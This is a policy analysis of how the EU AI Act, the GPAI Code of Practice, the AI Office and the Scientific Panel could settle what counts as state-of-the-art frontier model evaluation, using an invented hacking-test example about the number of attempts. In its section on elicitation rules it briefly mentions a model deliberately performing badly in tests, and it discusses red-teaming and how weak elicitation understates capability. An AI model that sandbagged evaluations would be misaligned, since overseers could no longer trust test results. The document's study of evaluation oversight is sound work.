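# Who could authoritatively establish the state of the art in frontier AI evaluation

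## What has to be established, and what makes a body an authority on it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a biological weapon. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires this testing from providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the legal category closest to frontier models. A provider is the company that develops such a model and places it on the market. In July 2025 the category covered models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

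Providers have to use test methods that reflect the "state of the art", but experts can disagree about which methods those are. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules contain no procedure for settling competing claims. The lack of a procedure has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained the power to enforce the duty. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Several bodies could settle competing claims: the AI Office itself, the scientists who advise it, government safety institutes, standards bodies, industry groups and the research community. To compare them, we first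 have to establish what they would decide and what would give their decision authority.

### Why the method decides the result

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do or could cause, in order to judge its risks. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers, and others are practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in software. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to make it misbehave. A human uplift study compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who do it without.

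The score from any of these methods depends on the set-up as well as the model. The set-up includes the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the computing time it gets, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. Evaluators adjust these things to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Weak elicitation produces a low score from a strong model, and a low score is often convenient for a company that wants to release its product.

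An invented example shows how much can hang on one such choice. A provider tests a model on a single hacking task, which is to break into a practice server and retrieve a file. Over many runs the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. One team of evaluators allows one attempt and reports a score of 5%. A second team allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the second team reports

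1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

With fifty attempts the figure would be about 92%. The model is the same throughout, and neither team has made a mistake.

The formula holds for one task with a fixed success rate, but it cannot be used to convert an average score over a set of tasks. A model that averages 5% over a hundred tasks may have a 5% chance on each, in which case ten attempts raise the average to 40%. Or it may solve five tasks every time and the other ninety-five never, in which case ten attempts change nothing. An outsider who sees only the published one-attempt average cannot tell these cases apart. Someone has to run the extra attempts, which takes access to the model and money for computing.

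Suppose the provider has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 20% on this task. The one-attempt score is well below that line and the ten-attempt score is well above it, so the number of attempts determines whether the safeguards apply. The provider may defend its one-attempt test by arguing that a real intruder who fails once sets off an alarm. A critic may answer that an intruder can rehearse on a private copy of the target, where nine failures have almost no consequence and a computer can check each result. Both are making claims about how attacks happen, and both could be right about different attackers. The legal dispute is only about whether the one-attempt test counts as the "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that EU rules call for.

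### The legal text

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not define "state of the art", and the phrase is hard to reconcile with "standardised", because a protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it for some time, and by then researchers may have found something better.

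Legislators chose the broad wording on purpose. The think tank interface explains in its account of the Code of Practice that specific rules for a fast-moving technology risk being obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but their process can take years. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the result as a legal obligation without a stable technical meaning, and argues that providers are left to define it.

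That is a fair reading of the Act alone, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice complicates it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provides the official text and lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with evaluations. From here on, "the Code" means that chapter.

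Signing is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) says in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET wrote in July 2025 that signatories enjoy, which is the legal benefit that comes with the EU's harmonised technical standards. A provider can therefore sign the Code, follow it as the provider understands it, and still face the objection that its tests fell short.

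Three terms in the Code's glossary carry most of the weight.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Whose judgement the definition refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time | The providers' |
| State of the art | The "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which lies further ahead than best practice | Nobody's |
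| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative | Nobody's; the standard is fitness for the purpose |

The Code sets a higher bar for evaluations than for safety mitigations, such as filters on a model's answers, which have to be "appropriate". Measure 3.2 commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to tools) and effects. The measure also requires some open-ended testing, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

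Appendix 3 supplies the detail. Its first part, Appendix 3.1, requires scientific rigour, which the Code divides into three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting. Large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data all help to show it.
- External validity means that the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test.
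- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The one-attempt hacking test could do well on two of these. If the provider runs it a thousand times and shares the code, the 5% figure will be accurate and anyone with access can reproduce it. The test is weaker on external validity, because one attempt may not resemble what an attacker would do.

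Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, bears more directly on the dispute. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberately performing badly in a test. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the way people are likely to use the model. This favours the critic, because a competent attacker will retry if possible. But the appendix gives no number of attempts, and the provider writes the risk scenario in which the attacker appears. For model theft, the Code's glossary describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million. There is no equivalent figure for misuse of the model, so a provider can justify a lighter test by assuming the attacker is a hurried amateur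 rather than a patient professional.

Appendix 3.3 extends the requirement to safeguards. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to test whether their mitigations work, including under attack. As in the hacking example, the reported result depends on the test method. If a filter lets through one harmful request in twenty, and a user can try ten phrasings of a request with independent results, the user gets through about 40% of the time. Depending on the method, the provider could report that the filter stops 95% of requests or that it fails against two in five persistent users.

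### The judge that the Code leaves out

The Code defines best practice by reference to what providers accept, so a survey of the main companies would settle most disputes about it. But the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, so the companies do not have the final say on what it is. Read strictly, the definition means that agreement among providers can never prove a method to be state of the art. Once all of them accept ten attempts as the best approach, ten attempts is best practice, and the state of the art is whatever research has moved on to. A looser reading, on which a method can be common and still be the best available, is more sensible in practice. It still requires someone to determine which method is the best available, and the Code does not appoint anyone to do so.

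Under Measure 10.1, providers must record why they chose each method they rely on to meet the Code, whether it is best practice, state of the art or something newer, and give that record to the AI Office on request. In their report on each model, they must also describe how they ran and scored the evaluations and how they elicited the model's capabilities. These clauses require the provider in the example to explain why it chose one attempt, but they don't specify what makes the explanation good enough.

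Measure 7.6 requires providers to update that report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. One of the listed grounds is a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods, so the provider is the first to judge whether such an improvement has happened. One of the Code's recitals states that more efficient methods with equal or better safety results "should be recognised as advancing the state of the art", but it does not specify who should recognise them.

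Under Measure 2.1, providers listing possible risks must take into account relevant information from the bodies one would expect to establish the state of the art: the AI Office, the Scientific Panel (the independent experts who advise the AI Office) and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed, such as the international network of government safety institutes. The measure gives none of these bodies a say on whether a test for those risks is good enough.

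Another recital comes closest to an assignment. Under it, signatories accept that the Code is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already explained that a future-proof code could refer to sources that change over time and that providers would follow, such as consensus standards, up-to-date risk registers and AI Office guidance. The AI Office could therefore settle disputes over method by issuing guidance, but the recital does not oblige it to do so or specify where it would get its answer.

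### California's answer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach to a similar problem. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these companies must publish a framework describing how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A later paragraph encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices".

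That section of California's law refers companies to standards bodies and industry consensus, which gives at least a rough answer to who decides, and it does not use the phrase "state of the art". The duty is also lighter, since a company has to describe how it approaches incorporating these sources and then comply with its own framework. If industry consensus allowed one attempt at the hacking task, a company that gave its model one attempt and reported this truthfully would face little legal risk under this section.

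To keep the law current, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the state's Department of Technology to review some of its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must review whether the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two classes of developer still fit technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It must also consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community. The review covers which models and companies fall under the law, but not testing methods.

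The Californian solution is easier to apply than the European one, but it sets a lower standard, because an industry consensus tends to settle on what most of its members already do. CSET judged in 2025 that the EU Code went far beyond current industry practice, so the two reference points did differ when the Code appeared. But someone outside the industry has to keep determining what the EU's higher standard is.

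### Three tasks in one word

To "establish" the state of the art can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one job.

**Finding out** which methods work best is research. For the hacking task, researchers would run the model with one, ten and a hundred attempts, and with better and worse tools, then compare the scores with what skilled attackers achieve using the same model. This produces evidence, such as a curve showing how the success rate rises with the number of attempts and what each further attempt costs.

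**Declaring** the answer means publishing a statement that others can use, with a date and a defined scope. An example would be "For hacking tasks where success can be checked automatically, an evaluation with fewer than ten attempts is no longer state of the art." Whoever makes the declaration has to choose between conflicting studies and withdraw the statement when it goes out of date. Even many good papers can't replace a declaration, because a provider can cite whichever one suits it.

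**Making it binding** means attaching legal consequences to the declaration, so that a provider that ignores it must either show that its own method is as good or pay a fine.

Existing institutions split these tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and publishes findings, but it has no statutory mandate, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) it cannot compel a change to a model based on those findings. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published a risk management framework that makes testing and evaluation a core activity, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* notes that the framework explicitly avoids prescribing what a sufficient evaluation is. The EU AI Office can enforce, but Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind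 Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that it has little power over the definitions it enforces against, which still depend partly on providers' own criteria.

Martino Lena also gives a reason to doubt that research will settle the matter. In her account, when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation are choices that someone makes, and providers do not have to disclose them as choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds a similar lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates, though it deals with a different part of the Act, the accuracy rules for high-risk AI systems.

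The objection is sound, but it applies to only part of the problem. How the success rate rises with the number of attempts is a factual question that a competent laboratory can answer by measurement. How many attempts a provider must make before it may stop depends on how much undetected risk the public should bear and how much testing a company should pay for. Better experiments will narrow the options, but someone still has to choose among them. Declaring the state of the art therefore always involves some judgement, which calls for a different kind of authority than measurement does, so the body that makes the declaration need not be the one that does the measuring.

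### Four yardsticks

Four qualities make a body's answer worth following. Their importance varies by task, and a body can be strong on one task and nearly useless on another.

Expertise is the ability to design, run and criticise evaluations in the field concerned. Testing for biological risk takes biologists as well as machine-learning engineers. The Code's requirements for evaluation teams offer a rough measure of expertise: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, providers should also give these teams adequate access to the model, including where appropriate its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period.

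Access to unreleased models is part of expertise because an evaluator who sees only the public version often cannot tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or a safeguard blocked it. A method that worked on last year's models may also fail on the next ones, and people who work with unreleased models will notice first.

An authority needs independence from both AI providers and politics. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This definition does not cover political pressure from a government that may want a lenient finding to attract investment, or a harsh one against a foreign competitor. Independence can also conflict with expertise, because an institute that relies on a provider's goodwill for access to unreleased models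 risks losing the access that made it expert if it publishes unwelcome conclusions.

Speed is the time from a change in the evidence to a usable answer. Under the Code, providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which gives a sense of the pace required. A declaration that takes three years to agree would describe methods for models that few people still use. The initial public consultation on the Code closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, two drafts drew 354 and 336 further survey responses, and the final text appeared the following July, about ten weeks after the date the Act had set. Ten months was quick for a document of that breadth, but it would be slow for a single question about the number of attempts in a hacking test.

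Legitimacy is what gives people who disagree with an answer a reason to accept it. It has four parts here:

- a mandate, meaning that a law or a public authority has given the body the task;
- openness, meaning that it publishes its reasons and considers evidence from outside;
- representation, so that those who would bear the risks have a voice beside the companies that create them;
- appeal, meaning a way to contest a decision and have it corrected.

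A research group can do without most of this because others can check its results and ignore them if they are wrong, but a body whose answer binds companies needs it. The provider in the example may have chosen one attempt in good faith, spent weeks on the test and released the model before anyone declared that ten was the minimum. It would reasonably want to know who decided this, on what evidence, from what date the rule applies, and where it can contest the decision.

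## The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only candidate that belongs to an institution that can fine a provider for testing a model badly. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models. The AI Office carries out this supervision and prepares the fines, and the Commission adopts them. Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office had to rely on their cooperation until its powers to compel them began a year later.

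### What it can do to a provider

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

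Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that refusing a request for information is punishable on its own and that the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

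In the dispute over the hacking test, the Office could first ask the provider why it allowed only one attempt. If the Office found the reasons unsatisfactory, it could run the task on the provider's model with ten or a hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute would need the provider's agreement to do the same.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed many of the Act's provisions but not the articles on supervising and fining model providers. It also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. For these products, the Office can enter business premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors. A dispute about how a provider tested the model itself still falls under the older articles, and the Office may need the same staff for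 both that work and its new tasks.

### Which of its statements bind

The Office and the Commission have five ways to say what counts as state of the art, and they differ greatly in legal force.

| Route | What it could settle about the hacking test | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | How many attempts the Office normally expects | No provider, though the Commission needs a good reason to depart from its own formal guidelines |
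| Assessment of a code | Whether a code that requires ten attempts covers the Act's duties | No provider, though signatories can rely on the code to show compliance |
| Request for information | Nothing directly; it obtains the provider's reasons | The provider that receives it, whose answer must be truthful |
| Decision on one provider | Whether a one-attempt test broke Article 55 | That provider |
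| Implementing act (binding detail that the Commission adds to a law) | How the Commission runs its own evaluations | Everyone the act covers |

Guidance is the quickest of these, and it can be informal. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 3 could set out what providers must do for their elicitation to count as "state-of-the-art". It would carry weight without being binding, and the Commission could revise it in months.

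Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union. The amending regulation removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. According to a recital, codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. So even if a revised Code required ten attempts, a provider that had not signed it could use another method and argue that this met the Act.

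Decisions on individual providers are therefore the only binding route that would establish the state of the art directly. Each decision is addressed to one provider, but other companies would study its reasons closely. The provider can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A provider that objects to guidance usually has to wait until the Commission applies it in a decision before challenging it in court.

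### From reviewing tests to grading testers

The AI Office began asking what makes a good evaluation well before it could enforce anything. In December 2024 it held a workshop on general-purpose models and systemic risk with more than 70 organisations. This led to its network of evaluators, which brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies. Its members are the people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in that workshop or a second one, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025.

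Organisations could submit their evaluations to the Brussels meeting through OpenReview, a website for peer review, according to *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*, the Danish version of the European Commission's announcement. Before the meeting, independent reviewers were to judge recent evaluations against criteria for a proportionate assessment of systemic risk. Reviewers and participants would then discuss the criteria, and a summary would record where evaluations already met them, where gaps remained and how to refine the criteria.

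This exercise came close to judging methods. If someone had submitted the one-attempt hacking test, the reviewers would have had to consider whether one attempt was enough for the risk it was meant to assess. Soon afterwards, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the reviews would inform an implementing act on how to conduct model evaluations. Under the Act, such rules cover the Commission's own evaluations, so they would affect a provider's tests mainly by comparison. For example, a company that reported 5% where the Commission found 40% would have to explain the difference.

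According to Bertuzzi, the Commission also told EU lawmakers in 2025 that it planned no more workshops. But it held another on 15 July 2026, this time about the people who do the testing. The Code commits providers, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators, so the Office needs to know how far it can trust their reports.

The European Commission published its *Call for participants* (2026) on 12 June and gave applicants nine days to apply. The Office chose participants for their experience in high-quality evaluations of systemic risk, such as red-teaming or uplift studies, or for influential work on how to govern such evaluations. Members of the network who focused on the topic only had to mention their membership. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online.

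At the workshop, the Office proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualification and their independence from the provider. Qualification means knowledge of the field concerned and skill in evaluation, and independence is defined much as it is in the Code. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence.

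Providers will often pay the outside evaluators they hire. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a contract can afford to lose it, but one that gets 60% could go out of business if it reports an unwelcome finding. The Code rules out financial dependence but doesn't say where between those two levels it begins. A scoring system has to define it with a number or at least a category.

The Office answered the concerns at the workshop and in the written report, which sets out its "current views" and allows for them to change as the field develops. The stated aim was to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, so the system is still some way from a finished standard. It is meant for evaluators that providers engage. The June call expressly excluded requirements for the Scientific Panel and for experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92.

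Grading evaluators answers the question of method only indirectly. A good score would show that a team can choose a sensible number of attempts, but of two teams with equally good scores, one could still choose one attempt and the other ten. A practical advantage is that the grading criteria should last longer than a fixed number of attempts would, because what makes a good evaluator changes more slowly than what makes a good test.

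The next workshop comes closer to the question. On 27 November 2026 the Office published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online meeting in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. One stated purpose is to exchange views on "the current state of the art" in this kind of assessment. The Office asks, among other things:

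- which qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline discussed in July, how to credit work they did under confidentiality agreements, and who could grade them, with the AI Office itself as one possibility;
- whether they should see models that a provider uses only internally, training data, usage logs and incident records, and who resolves disputes about the scope of the assessment;
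- what they may publish, and on what grounds and for how long a provider may delay or black out their findings.

Applicants must submit proposals, and the call offers existing ones by Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum as models. The Office will select participants based on these proposals and merge the submissions into one document, which participants can comment on before they meet. This is a more thorough way to find out what experts think than inviting them to a discussion, because it produces a written text that others can compare with the outcome. It also gives an advantage to organisations that have already carried out embedded evaluations or published proposals for them, and these organisations have a stake in the outcome.

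### What the first requests asked

On 24 August 2026, the Office sent providers formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to know already whether their models fall under the systemic-risk rules, to have their documentation ready, and to either follow the Code or comply in another way.

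In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of what the requests covered. The Commission asked how providers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models received requests, but others did not because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

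Two of those topics concern outsiders, which fits the July workshop. The Office seems to judge a provider's testing partly by who else took part, how much they could see and whether the provider listened to them. None of the topics Virkkunen listed covers elicitation settings, such as the number of attempts, although the Article 55 questions may. The questions went privately to some companies, so a provider that received no request learns little about what the regulator considers adequate.

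The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a specific meaning elsewhere in the Act. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision is compulsory, and the company can challenge it in court. According to Euractiv, the rules for models are stricter. Companies must answer the first request, and if they do not, the Commission can issue a second request and then a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about safety incidents.

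### How it measures up

**Expertise** is the Office's weak point. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. This unofficial press figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If the staff were divided evenly, nine people would cover each risk for all providers, and some of them will be managing cases instead of running tests.

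The legislators seem to have seen the problem, since the amending regulation requires adequate resources for the Office and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". Both provisions are subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify evaluation results. Although the signatories want tougher enforcement and so have reason to stress the gap, the unit's size is consistent with their argument. Its nine people can judge whether a provider's reasons for a one-attempt test are plausible, but they would need outside help to measure how success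 rises with the number of attempts across many tasks and models.

**Independence** from providers is strong because the Office can demand access, so it risks less than a voluntary tester by publishing an unwelcome conclusion. Independence from politics is weaker, because the Commission also promotes European AI and conducts trade and technology diplomacy. According to Uuk, the Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work at one advisory meeting in November. The Commission is also drafting a strategy for industrial AI and seeking a global agreement on AI rules, which requires American support. A finding that a large American company had tested its model poorly would arrive during those talks. The Office would have good reason to publish the technical basis of such a finding, so that others could check whether a European company would have failed the same test.

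The Office's **speed** is better than the reputation of EU institutions suggests. It sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to enforce. The July workshop took 131 days from the call to the published report, which is shorter than the Code's six-month cycle for updating model reports. If the January workshop follows the same timetable, its report will come out in the spring of 2027. But these are only the times for collecting views. Nobody yet knows how long the Office would need to turn a report into a firm statement that one attempt is too few. The first binding decision will take longer still, because the provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it.

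The Office is strongest on **legitimacy**. It has a clear mandate from elected legislators, and providers can appeal to a court. It announces its workshops publicly and reports on them, but the requests for information are confidential. Representation is the weakest part of its legitimacy. Choosing the July participants for their expertise made sense for a technical discussion, but it means that some of the organisations advising on the scoring system may later be scored under it. People who would suffer from a cyberattack or a biological weapon had no representatives of their own. The Act's Advisory Forum, which has one co-chair for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, could fill part of that gap if the Office consulted it on such questions.

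### One body in three roles

A provider could object that the Office would write the standard, interpret it and punish companies for missing it. Independent experts drafted the Code, but the Office can issue the guidance by which signatories have agreed to interpret it, and the Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate and decides on fines. The Commission also publishes guidelines, investigates companies and fines them under EU competition law. Combining these roles is more troubling here because the standard is so vague that a provider might not learn what it requires until the Commission fines it.

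Defenders of the arrangement point to the courts and to outside experts. The courts are a real check on unfair fines. They usually leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they examine whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A decision based on the claim that ten attempts is normal, with no study to support it, would risk being annulled. The threat of review pushes the Office to collect evidence and publish criteria before it acts.

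Courts can do much less about a regulator that is too lenient. A fined provider can sue, and a member state can challenge a Commission decision, but a member of the public who thinks the Office accepted a weak test rarely can, because EU law generally requires that a decision affect the person individually. If the Office never takes a decision, there may be nothing to review. Cases also often take several years, by which time the model and the test may both be obsolete.

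Outside experts could correct errors in either direction, and much faster. But in the workshops, the Office chooses the experts, sets the questions and can disregard the answers. The experts' influence depends on how much of the exchange the Office publishes. If a report shows that most participants wanted ten attempts and the Office settled for one, it will have to explain that choice to lawmakers and the press. If the report gives only the Office's current views, nobody outside the meeting can tell whether the experts disagreed. Experts would be a stronger check if they had their own legal role and could raise a problem without being invited.

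## The Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office

Article 68 of the AI Act gives the Scientific Panel a legal role that the workshop participants lack, and its members may raise problems without being invited to. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can warn the Office about systemic risks, advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and help national authorities check AI products when asked. It also contributes to tools and methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common scoring rule.

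The panel's work on methods could extend to the dispute over the hacking test. It could issue an opinion that one attempt is too few, but its advice is not binding, so the provider and the AI Office could both ignore it. The opinion would have legal consequences only if the Commission relied on it in a decision.

### How the panel reaches an opinion

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel's tasks are assigned and carried out. For each task, the European Commission consults the panel's chair and chooses members by expertise and availability, taking possible conflicts of interest into account. It may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The panel can hold hearings with outsiders to gather evidence. Its secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's in-house research service, organises these hearings and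 must publish their conclusions.

The regulation sets no majority for adopting an opinion. It leaves voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which must also cover a "silence procedure". Under such a procedure, a text normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The secretariat publishes adopted opinions unless doing so would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union".

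The rapporteur may need the provider's records to judge a real test. At least a third of the members, or 20 of 60, must authorise the request, and the rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the records. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the records from the provider, but only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, so the other 57 members have to rely on what those three can tell them.

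Members may also start work on their own initiative, so the panel is more than a consultancy. But the Commission pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested, and only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for a provider's records.

### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The procedure has four steps:

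1. Members draft the alert, which names a contact at the provider and sets out the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of 60, vote for it.
3. The AI Office processes the alert within two weeks. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks begin only when the alert is complete.
4. The Office either uses its powers, for instance by evaluating the model, or closes the alert. Before it acts it informs the AI Board, and if it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission on the measures.

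If the AI Office refuses a request for records, it must tell the panel why, but the implementing regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert. The regulation's list of documents to publish also omits alerts, so the Office could close one without the public ever learning of it.

Poor testing alone is not grounds for an alert. If a provider gave its model only one attempt at the hacking task, the panel would still need reason to suspect a concrete risk, such as evidence that the model breaks into real networks when it can retry. A dispute purely about method belongs in an opinion.

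### The sixty members

The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). More than 1,000 people had applied, according to Michely's *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and represent neither an employer nor a government.

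At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets at least one seat if a suitable candidate applies, and none gets more than three. The European Commission's list of members includes 49 people from these countries, one more than the minimum. All 27 member states have a national on the panel, as do Iceland and Norway. The other eleven members include citizens of Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

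Before the appointments, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) criticised these quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the Act, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert in a field this young. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules and to favour people who had tested companies' advanced models from the outside.

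The one-per-country minimum accounts for 29 of the 60 seats. The members who fill those seats may be as strong as the rest, because all applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and proven scientific impact. But the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists eight fields through which applicants could qualify, including model evaluation, providers' cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Far fewer than 60 members may therefore be able to judge an elicitation method in detail.

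### Testing the panel's independence

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Read literally, the ban covers a member's own contracts but not their employer's, so it would not exclude an employee of an evaluation company, even if that company earns its income from providers.

The declaration of interests is broader. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts from the past five years, along with research funding for themselves or their institution. They also had to list current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field, patents that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and they can reject the applicant or bar the member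 from certain discussions, drafting work or votes.

Those questions raise difficulties for some of the members. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, 2026) and contributed to WMDP, a benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge relevant to building weapons. If the panel had to decide whether such benchmarks are still state of the art, Mazeika would be judging his own work. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for providers and whose proposal the AI Office used as an example in its call on embedded evaluation. Stricter rules on outside testing would increase demand for such organisations' work, although their need for access to models can also encourage them to be lenient.

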